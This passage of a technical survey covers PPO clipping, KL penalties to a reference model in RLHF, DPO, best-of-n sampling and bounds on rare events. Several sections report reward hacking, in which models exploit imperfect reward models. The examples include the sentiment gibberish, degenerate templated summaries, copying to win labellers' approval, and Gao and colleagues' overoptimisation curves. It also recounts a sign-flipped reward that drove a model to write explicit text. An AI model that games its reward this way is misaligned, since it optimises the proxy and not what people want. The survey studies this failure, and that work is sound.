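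In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) measured ratios on a simulated four-legged ant. With the best-performing clip range, 0.1, the ratios ran from about 0.007 to 4.48, even though the learning rate fell steadily to zero. More passes over each batch produced more extreme ratios. Sun and colleagues therefore removed clipping and stopped the passes once the average of |ρ−1| exceeded a threshold. For actions drawn from π_old, this average is twice the average total variation distance, so it is a direct measure of how far the policy has moved. The method outperformed PPO on many control tasks.

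The theorem behind this stopping rule is much weaker than the experimental result. Apart from a common factor, it guarantees an improvement of at least the surrogate gain minus a penalty, which is γ/(1−γ) times the largest advantage times the average of |ρ−1|. The surrogate gain can't exceed the largest advantage times the same average, so when the discount factor γ is 0.5 or more, the penalty is at least as large as the gain and the theorem never guarantees an improvement.

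### The adaptive KL penalty

The 2017 paper also describes a version of PPO that subtracts β · KL(π_old‖π_new) from the surrogate instead of clipping it. As with clipping, the reference policy is the current policy, π_old. After each update, the algorithm doubles β if the average divergence is more than 1.5 times a chosen target, and halves β if it is below the target divided by 1.5.

Schulman and colleagues compared the versions on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million time steps on each. They scaled the scores so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1.

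| Version | Best setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target of 0.01 nats | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 3 | 0.72 |
| No clipping or penalty | – | −0.39 |

Clipping did best, but only when ε was well chosen. It scored 0.76 with ε = 0.1 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3, so the choice of ε mattered about as much as the choice between clipping and a penalty. One task caused the negative score in the last row, because the version with neither clipping nor a penalty did much worse than random behaviour on it. In a separate comparison, PPO with clipping beat TRPO and several other methods on almost all the robot tasks.

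### What produced PPO's advantage

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) examined whether clipping was responsible for PPO's lead over TRPO. They found nine additions in the standard PPO code, which they call code-level optimisations. The 2017 paper barely described these or left them out, and the TRPO code it was compared with lacked them. They include rescaling rewards, normalising observations, setting the network's initial weights in a particular way and sometimes lowering the learning rate during training.

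They tested PPO and TRPO with and without these additions on three simulated robots, after tuning each combination. Each average in the table comes from at least 80 trained agents.

| | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

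The usual comparison is between PPO with the code-level optimisations and TRPO without them, and PPO leads by 220 to 501 points. When neither method has the optimisations, PPO leads by 99 points on the hopper and 88 on the humanoid, and trails by 56 on the walker. When both have them, TRPO is well ahead on the humanoid and slightly behind on the other two. Most of PPO's apparent advantage therefore came from the optimisations. In a separate test of four of them, reward scaling, the initial weights and the falling learning rate each had a significant effect.

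Engstrom and colleagues also measured how far each update moved the policy. On the humanoid task, TRPO kept almost exactly to its limit of 0.07 nats on the average KL divergence. PPO had no such limit, but its average divergence also stayed small, with or without the additions. The largest ratios consistently exceeded 1.2 under all three methods. The average divergence can still be small because a few extreme ratios contribute little to it. Measurements on fresh data were similar.

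Without the additions, the divergence rose as training went on, but with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell. Both versions used the same clipped objective, so clipping alone can't explain the difference. At the start of each update every ratio is 1, so clipping doesn't affect the first step, whose size depends on the gradient and the learning rate.

### PPO without clipping

If the optimiser largely determines the size of the update, a small enough learning rate should keep the policy close without clipping. Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO without clipping, tuning the learning rate and the choice of code-level optimisations. It scored 2,867 on the walker, 2,371 on the hopper and 831 on the humanoid. Compared with full PPO, it scored clearly lower on the walker, somewhat lower on the hopper and roughly the same on the humanoid. The comparison slightly favours the unclipped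 version, because full PPO used the standard set of code-level optimisations instead of a tuned one.

The best learning rates for the unclipped version were 5 to 7.5 times lower than for full PPO. This may explain why removing the limit was so harmful in 2017, when Schulman and colleagues searched over the clip range and the penalty settings but kept the other settings fixed.

Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, measured the KL divergence directly on eight simulated robot tasks. With a small learning rate, PPO without clipping kept the average divergence between successive policies small throughout training, as full PPO did. The divergence stayed small when they increased the number of passes over each batch from 10 to 20 or 30, although performance fell. Beyond 30 passes, successive policies often diverged.

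The optimiser can act as a limit because N gradient steps with learning rate α, each with its gradient capped at length c, can move the parameters by at most Nαc. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) uses this bound to describe the neighbourhood within which PPO searches. But parameter changes of the same size can have very different effects on behaviour, and the bound applies to plain gradient steps. PPO usually uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradients, so capping them doesn't limit its steps in the same way.

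Garg and colleagues propose that clipping mainly protects against outliers. A few samples with extreme ratios or advantages can dominate the gradient, and clipping removes many of the extreme ratios. To test this, they removed all of PPO's clipping, split each minibatch into blocks, and combined the blocks' gradients with a type of median. This performed nearly as well as full PPO on seven of the eight tasks, so in these experiments robust averaging and a small learning rate provided most of the benefit of clipping.

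### The reply from mirror learning

Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, argue that PPO has a guarantee of its own and doesn't need a trust region. They consider updates that maximise the new policy's expected advantage minus a "drift", which is a charge for changing the policy. The drift must never be negative, and both the drift and its gradient must be zero at π_old. The clipped objective has this form, with the drift equal to the amount by which clipping lowers the surrogate:

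drift in s = E_old[max(0, (ρ − clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)) · A)]

Suppose the learner maximises the clipped objective exactly. In any state, keeping the old policy gives an expected advantage of zero and a drift of zero. The new policy must do at least as well, so its expected advantage is at least as large as its drift, which is never negative. Since this is true in every state, the performance difference lemma implies that the return cannot fall, whichever states the new policy visits. Kuba and colleagues also prove that repeated updates converge to the best possible return.

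This guarantee does not require the new policy to be close to π_old. In the two-state problem, an exact maximiser of the clipped objective never switches out of j and can switch out of i with any probability from 0.208 to 1. All of these policies are better than π_old, and some are about as far from it as a policy can be. The argument is essentially the same as for classical policy iteration with exact values, which Kuba and colleagues treat as the special case with no drift.

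In practice, PPO estimates its advantages from samples and a learned value function, so an action that looks better may be worse. The proof also assumes that the learner can choose the best policy separately in each state. A neural network can't do this, because a change that helps in common states may hurt in rare ones. PPO also doesn't find the exact maximum, since it takes a limited number of gradient steps on a finite batch. Tan and colleagues write that the clipped objective benefits from the guarantee, but the proof covers only the idealised update.

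The theorem also gives the same guarantee to updates without clipping, so it can't explain why clipping helped so much in 2017. Kuba and colleagues do use it to explain why the adaptive KL version "failed in practice". They argue that sudden changes in β make the penalty discontinuous, which the theorem does not allow. But that version scored 0.74, slightly more than the best fixed penalty, which meets the theorem's conditions. Their experiments used three toy problems with one run per method, and did not include PPO's clipping among the drifts tested.

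### Clipping with a group average

Much of the later work on language models uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the learned value function with a group average. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also subtracts a KL penalty for distance from a fixed reference model, so it discourages moving far from either the policy that sampled the answers or the reference model.

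## 2017–2023: language models are tuned under a KL penalty to a fixed reference model

Conservative policy iteration, TRPO and PPO keep each new policy close to the current one because their estimates are reliable only near it. When researchers began to tune language models with reinforcement learning, they added a penalty for distance from a model that stays fixed throughout training, in order to preserve the fluency the language model already had. The reward covers only part of what people want from an answer, so unrestricted training can raise the reward while ruining the text. Once the reward itself came from a model of human judgements, the penalty also helped keep the text similar to that model's training data, where its scores are most reliable.

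### A fixed copy of the trained model

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, tuned neural networks that write sequences one symbol at a time (the paper appeared at a conference in 2017). Earlier projects had also trained a network on data before applying reinforcement learning, but the second stage overwrote much of what the network had learned in the first. Jaques and colleagues kept an unchanged copy of the network as the reference policy. One of their algorithms adapts Ψ-learning, a method from 2012 that penalised distance from the previous iteration's policy, and replaces that moving anchor with the fixed copy. They maximised

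E[r]/c − KL(π‖π_ref)

where r is the reward for a whole sequence. Multiplying by c gives E[r] − c·KL(π‖π_ref), so c is the coefficient that later work calls β.

Their first task was to compose melodies. The reward came from rules in a composition textbook, such as staying in key and repeating motifs, with a penalty of 100 for each excessively repeated note. With c = 0.5, the share of notes in overlong repetitions fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners rated the tuned networks' melodies above the original network's. A network trained on the reward alone drifted until its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the original network. That corresponds to a probability of 0.026 per note, about the same as choosing at random among the 38 possible symbols. The researchers chose c by ear. Larger values kept the melodies closer to the original network's but made them sound worse.

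The second task was to generate drug-like molecules, with c = 2.85. The network could exploit the reward by repeatedly writing a lone "N" or a long chain of carbon atoms, so the researchers added penalties for both. The tuned network still tended to generate simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. One reason was that carbon was already very likely under the original network, and a penalty for distance does little to discourage an exploit that the reference policy already produces often.

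### A learned reward and a target distance

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Paid labellers chose the best of four texts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict their choices. They then trained the language model with PPO on a penalised reward for each answer y:

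R(y) = r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The second term is a bonus for an answer that is less likely under the policy than under the reference. Its average over answers sampled from the policy is −β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep outputs varied and within the range where the reward model was valid. In two of their tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition. Labellers judged only whether a story continuation was positive or vividly descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

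Runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For the story tasks, the researchers therefore set a target for the divergence and adjusted β during training:

β ← β(1 + 0.1e), where e = (KL − target)/target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

Each adjustment changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 adjustments. The KL targets were 10 nats for positive text and 6 nats for descriptive text, or 0.42 and 0.25 nats per token over 24 new tokens. Labellers preferred continuations from the model tuned with 5,000 human comparisons to the original model's in 88% of cases for positive text and 86% for descriptive text.

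Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty to maximize its score from an automatic sentiment classifier. The average score reached about 8, equivalent to a 99.97% probability of positive sentiment under the classifier, but the text was gibberish such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness without comparing the policy to a reference, didn't fix this.

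During the project, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model optimised for the opposite of what the researchers wanted while the KL penalty kept its text fluent. Because the labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

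### The best policy under the penalty

The policy that maximises E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) has a simple form. For a given prompt, let Z be the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

If we substitute this for r in the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel:

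E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. Its probabilities are those of the reference policy, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose a prompt has three candidate answers, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy almost never gives the answer with reward 2.

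| | π_ref | π* with β = 1 | π* with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (reward 0) | 0.900 | 0.765 | 0.024 |
| Probability of B (reward 1) | 0.099 | 0.229 | 0.391 |
| Probability of C (reward 2) | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.586 |
| Average reward | 0.10 | 0.24 | 1.56 |
| KL(π*‖π_ref), nats | 0 | 0.08 | 4.18 |

C remains rare with β = 1 but becomes the most common answer with β = 0.2, 586 times as likely as before. A fourth answer with zero probability under the reference policy would stay at zero for any reward, because the exponential factor would multiply zero. Language models give almost every text a nonzero probability, so this guarantee rarely applies. An answer can also remain unlearned because it is so rare that training never samples it.

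When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to write summaries, copying from the source text went from rare to common. For this task they fixed the KL coefficient at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. The original model began its summary with the first three words of the text 10% of the time for news and 1.3% for Reddit. After tuning, the rates were 78% and 28%, and the models mostly copied whole sentences. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy, and that the reward model had therefore learned to score it highly. The penalty discouraged copying only slightly, because the original model already copied occasionally.

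The formula describes the policy that training would produce if it found the exact optimum. On the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues reweighted many samples from the reference model to estimate the best possible reward at each distance from it. After two million training samples, the tuned policies' rewards were still well below this estimate, although further training closed most of the gap.

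### Smaller coefficients and larger models

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the same penalised reward for Reddit summaries, with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. The reference was the pretrained model after further training on human-written summaries, instead of the pretrained model itself as before. With β = 0.05, labellers preferred the smaller tuned model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on examples.

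A coefficient of 0.05 is a light penalty. The difference between two summaries' rewards estimates the log-odds that a labeller would prefer the first, so a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance that the labeller would choose it. In the formula for π*, the same lead multiplies the reference model's odds of producing that summary rather than the other by exp(1/0.05) = exp(20), or about 485 million. A modest difference in reward could therefore outweigh almost any preference in the reference model if training ran to the optimum.

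Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise a policy against an earlier reward model by training with a range of KL coefficients. As the penalty weakened, labellers' ratings first rose and then fell, while the predicted ratings kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The researchers also published samples from a policy 250 nats from the reference, which is more than 5 nats per token for a summary of at most 48 tokens. Almost every summary followed one template, with the same misspellings and a plea for help at the end. For example, one said that a landlord who had not repaired a fridge "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair".

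In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the procedure from summaries to the general requests that customers sent to OpenAI. They trained GPT-3 on demonstrations written by labellers, trained a reward model on labellers' rankings, and then ran PPO with the demonstration-trained model as both starting point and reference. Labellers preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. KL penalty coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were about 0.01 to 0.02.

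InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing in updates that raise the probability of ordinary pretraining text. The KL penalty averages over answers that the tuned model gives, so it increases little when the model drops many of the reference's answers. The pretraining updates average over a fixed body of text, so they discourage the model from making any of that text unlikely, including text it would no longer write itself.

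None of these projects derived β from a theorem. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) chose it "in an ad-hoc way", aiming for a reasonable divergence, and mostly used 0.02. The best value also depends on the reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but a 70-billion-parameter one allowed smaller values.

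### A price without a maximum

A KL penalty subtracts β from the objective for each nat of divergence but, unlike a constraint, sets no maximum, so a large enough reward can move the policy far from the reference. In the example with β = 1, suppose the reward model wrongly assigns C a reward of 10 instead of 2. The probability of C under π* rises from 0.6% to 95%, and the divergence rises from 0.08 to 6.4 nats, although β is unchanged. A constraint of 0.08 nats would have kept the probability of C at or below about 3%, whatever its reward.

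Like any penalty, the price does imply a ceiling that depends on the reward. The reference policy is always available at a distance of zero, so the penalised reward of π* is at least the reference's average reward, and therefore

KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ (E_π*[r] − E_ref[r])/β

In the table, the ceilings are 0.14 nats for β = 1 and 7.3 nats for β = 0.2, while the actual divergences are 0.08 and 4.18. The formula for π* also shows that the ceiling exceeds the divergence by exactly KL(π_ref‖π*). When the two policies are close, the divergence is nearly the same in both directions, so the actual divergence is about half the ceiling.

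At the coefficients used for language models, the KL penalty allows a large divergence from the reference model. With β = 0.05, a gain of 5 in average reward allows up to 100 nats. A gain of only 0.1 allows up to 2 nats, the point at which Pinsker's inequality stops limiting the total variation distance. The gain is calculated from the reward model's scores, so an error that inflates them also raises the limit on divergence.

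If the highest and lowest possible rewards are known to differ by W, no answer can be more than exp(W/β) times as likely under π* as under the reference policy. This limit does not depend on training. The expected value of any non-negative cost therefore rises by at most a factor of exp(W/β), which is the kind of guarantee a quantilizer gives with q = exp(−W/β). In the example, W is 2, so the factor is 7.4 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.2. For β = 0.05 it is e⁴⁰, which is far too large to be useful.

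The adaptive coefficient of Ziegler and colleagues restores something like a constraint, because β rises whenever the policy's KL divergence from the reference model exceeds a target. But β reacts slowly and controls an average over prompts and samples, so the policy can exceed the target for a while.

### Two limits at once

PPO with this penalty limits the policy in two ways. It clips updates around the current policy and penalizes distance from the reference. In the story tasks, Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million samples in batches of 1,024, or about 2,000 rounds of updates. In each round, clipping was relative to the policy that had generated the batch, while the penalty used the same reference throughout training.

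Clipping alone would not limit the policy's total distance from the reference model, because small steps can add up. The KL penalty counteracts this drift by growing as an answer's probability rises above its probability under the reference model.

The KL penalty does not replace clipping. PPO calculates the penalised reward when it samples an answer, then makes several passes over the batch (four in these projects). The penalty stays fixed during those passes, however far the policy moves. Until the next batch, only clipping and the size of the gradient steps restrain the policy. Neither the penalty nor clipping came with a theorem about the return. Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. trained without a discount (γ = 1), which makes the penalty term in TRPO's bound infinite.

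Stiennon and colleagues also used separate networks for the policy and the value function, because with shared parameters, updates to the value function could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. PPO's clipping does not prevent this, since it applies only to the policy term of the objective.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here the hypotheses are answers, π_ref is the prior and exp(r/β) is the likelihood, up to a constant factor. Korbak, Perez and Buckley adopted this interpretation in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), which is listed among the contributions to Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024).

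We can illustrate the likelihood with a judge who accepts each answer y with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward. With β = 0.2 in the example, the judge always accepts C, but accepts B only about once in 148 times and A about once in 22,026. If answers are drawn from the reference policy, the ones the judge accepts follow π* exactly. This procedure samples from π* without any training, but the judge would accept only about one draw in 586.

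In this interpretation, training has a definite target distribution, π*. The identity in the derivation shows that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising KL(π‖π*). This is variational inference, which fits a manageable distribution to a posterior that is hard to sample from directly. Without the penalty, the target would be a policy that always gives the answer with the highest reward, even if many others were almost as good. The penalty makes diversity part of the target by keeping some probability on every answer that the reference gives.

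In this reading, β also determines how strongly the reward counts as evidence. If exp(r) is the likelihood of one observation, then β = 1 gives an ordinary Bayesian update. A coefficient of 0.05 raises that likelihood to the twentieth power, as if twenty independent observations had all given the same result. This is reasonable only if the reward is much more reliable than its scale suggests. Bayes' rule takes the prior and the likelihood as given, so if the reward model overrates an answer, the posterior does too.

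### Direct preference optimisation

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to remove the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a labeller has chosen one answer from each pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) presents DPO as following from the solution of the KL-penalised problem.

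The usual model of preferences, which Stiennon and colleagues also used to train their reward model, gives the probability that a labeller prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The rearranged formula for π* expresses each reward in terms of a probability ratio. The term β ln Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

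r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β ln(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β ln(π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))

This removes the main obstacle to using the formula directly, since Z is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can calculate it for a language model. DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained and adjusts that policy to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a pair with chosen answer y₁ and rejected answer y₂, the loss is

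−ln σ(β ln(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β ln(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)))

In the example with β = 0.2, the log-ratio is 6.37 for C and −3.63 for A. The difference is 10, and multiplying it by β gives 2, the difference between their rewards. The policy therefore predicts that labellers will prefer C to A 88% of the time. If labellers choose at exactly the rates the rewards imply, and the data include enough comparisons between all the answers, the policy that minimises the loss is π*.

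DPO works like ordinary supervised learning. It needs no samples from the policy during training and does not clip updates around a current policy. Only the reference policy constrains the learned policy, through the probability ratios.

β limits distance less reliably in DPO than in the penalised objective, because the limit depends on labellers sometimes disagreeing. If every labeller who compared C with A chose C, the loss would keep falling as the gap between the log-ratios grew, and the best-fitting policy would give A a probability of zero for any β. The implied difference in reward would then be infinite, and so would the upper bound on the distance. Preference data often look unanimous even when people disagree, because a pair may receive only one label. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one per comparison. A large enough network can fit each such label as if it were unanimous,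 so in practice DPO also depends on small learning rates and early stopping to limit the distance.

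## 2022–2024: what a KL limit guarantees when the reward is wrong

The improvement theorems for conservative policy iteration and TRPO cover only the training reward, so they guarantee nothing about the true reward when the two differ. A limit on the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy still holds when the training reward is wrong. It limits how likely the new policy can make any event, including harms the designers never listed, though only weakly for rare events. Whether it also keeps the true reward from falling depends on how the training reward differs from the true one.

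### How likely a rare event can become

Suppose an event has probability p under the reference policy and q under a new one. The event can be anything that depends on the answer, such as the model revealing a password. Sort all possible answers into two groups, those in which the event occurs and those in which it doesn't. Comparing only the groups' total probabilities ignores any differences within a group, so it can't give a larger divergence than comparing the full policies. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, and it gives

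q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ KL(new‖ref)

The left side equals

q ln(1/p) + (1−q) ln(1/(1−p)) + q ln q + (1−q) ln(1−q)

The second term is never negative, and the last two terms together are never below −ln 2, their value at q = 1/2. Therefore

q ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p)

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) prove a more general version by the same two steps in *Fano's inequality for random variables*. Their results also cover any cost that always lies between 0 and 1. If the cost averages p under the reference policy, its average under the new policy obeys the same bound.

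If the reference policy does something once in a million answers, the bound allows a policy 10 nats away, the distance Ziegler and colleagues aimed for with positive text, to do it in 77% of answers. This is close to exact. The new policy can keep the reference's proportions within each group and change only the totals, in which case the first inequality becomes an equality, and solving it gives a maximum of 76%. A cap of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, on the probability ratio would allow only 2.2%. (A quantilizer provides a cap of this kind.)

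The table shows the largest probability that each limit allows for an event with p = one in a million.

| KL limit, nats | Simple bound | Exact maximum | Ratio capped at e^KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 12.3% | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 10 | 77% | 76% | 2.2% |

A KL limit is a poor safeguard against rare events because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the learned and reference policies' probabilities. Making a one-in-a-million event certain requires a divergence of 13.8 nats, and making the event a thousand times rarer under the reference policy adds only 6.9 nats. A limit of 10 nats guarantees that an event's probability stays below 1% only if its probability under the reference policy is less than about 10⁻⁴³⁷.

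A limit on KL(ref‖new) would be weaker still. A limit of 1.5 nats would let the probability of the event rise from one in a million to 77%, because this divergence is averaged over the reference policy's answers, which almost never include the event.

Gerchinovitz and colleagues' general version shows that the bound also holds for averages over prompts, but the averaged bound doesn't limit the event's probability on any single prompt. With an average KL of 10 nats, the new policy could make the event certain on 72% of prompts if it matched the reference on the rest.

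*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same reduction to two groups to find the smallest divergence with which a model can learn to solve a mathematics problem. For example, going from a 1% to a 50% chance of success requires a divergence of at least 1.6 nats. The same formula applies to skills and harms, so a KL limit tight enough to rule out a rare harm would also prevent the model from learning an equally rare skill.

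### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to optimise a proxy reward is best-of-n sampling, which requires no training. It draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that best-of-64 sampling did better than reinforcement learning in WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser. This may be because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

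An answer can be selected only if it appears among the n draws, so its probability of being selected is at most n times its probability under the reference policy. The same bound holds for any set of answers.

To find the KL divergence, give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. If no two draws ever tie, u is uniform under the reference policy, and the highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average of ln u under that density is −1/n, so

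KL = E[ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹)] = ln n − (n−1)/n

Researchers long treated ln n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference language model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is only an upper bound, because a language model can produce the same answer more than once. If a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and grows without limit as n increases. The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the most likely answer. With n = 100 and no answer more likely than one in a million, the error is below 0.02 nats.

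Best-of-n reaches a divergence of 10 nats when n is about 60,000. The one-in-a-million event then has a probability of at most 6%, while a limit of 10 nats alone would allow 76%. Best-of-n is therefore much safer for rare events than its KL divergence alone implies.

When the reward is bounded, the best policy under a KL penalty also has a cap on its probability ratio to the reference policy. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) notes that for a reward of 0 or 1 the cap is e^(1/β), which is again about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Other policies at the same KL divergence may exceed this cap.

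### Gold and proxy rewards

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen human ratings fall as they optimised harder against a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels.

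They then optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL, measured from the initial policy, the following curves fit the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

R is the change in gold score, and a and b are fitted separately for each method. By differentiating, we find that the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at four times its peak KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at 7.4 times its peak KL divergence. Beyond these return points, the policy is worse than it was before optimisation.

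Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory because it implies an infinite slope at the start.

Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

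OpenAI reported that in the settings it had studied so far, such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats of KL divergence before the true objective began to fall. This figure is a rule of thumb from one laboratory's early models, and Gao and colleagues found that the divergence at which the true objective peaks changes with the size of the reward model. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or true reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially and add little divergence.

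They attribute the shape of the curves to two kinds of error, the first of which is ordinary noise. If the gold score and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any proxy gain is real, and the gold score keeps rising. This noise therefore can't explain the fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the second kind of error, which occurs on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

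The gold score comes from a model of human judgement, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want. The gold and proxy models also shared an architecture, so their errors may have been more alike than those of a reward model and a person.

### A penalty that worked like early stopping

Most of these experiments used no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its coefficient, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the initial one. A larger coefficient made training settle at a smaller distance, but an unpenalised run stopped at that distance would have had the same gold score.

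The penalty raised the proxy score at each KL distance from the initial policy, so it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. One would expect this from a method that finds a better trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence when the extra proxy reward brings no extra gold reward. PPO's limit on how far each update moves from the current policy also slowed the movement away from the initial policy, and it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty. The researchers could not explain why.

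Gao and colleagues found no evidence that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance from the reference policy. They tested only one environment and one set of models, and cautioned that the result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says instead that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given distance, but may require more training steps.

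Their fitted curves suggest another remedy: collecting new comparisons during training and updating the reward model. Suppose the designers do this after each of k equal stretches, whose distances add up to d. If a and b stay the same, the final gold score is higher by b·d·ln k. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large k, because the predicted gain grows without limit as the stretches get shorter.

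### Later measurements

Direct preference optimisation and its relatives, which do not use a separate reward model, show a similar fall in true reward at higher KL divergences, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

Other researchers asked whether distance from the reference policy is the right quantity to limit. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that, across a range of KL coefficients, the gold reward kept rising under the penalty only while the policy stayed fairly close to the initial one. A method that instead kept the policy to answers covered by the reward model's training data avoided overoptimisation at larger KL divergences. The policies near the reference only partly overlap with those on which the reward model is accurate.

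Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the useful KL divergence depends on the amount of preference data. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality then limits the gain in true reward, for any t > 0, to

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

Choosing the best t bounds the gain at σ√(2·KL), which is 4.5 standard deviations when the KL is 10 nats. This matches the square-root rise at the start of Gao and colleagues' curves.

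The preference data impose a second limit, because they carry no information about answers that never appear in a comparison. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If a share s of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

σ√(2·min(KL, ln(1+2sM)))

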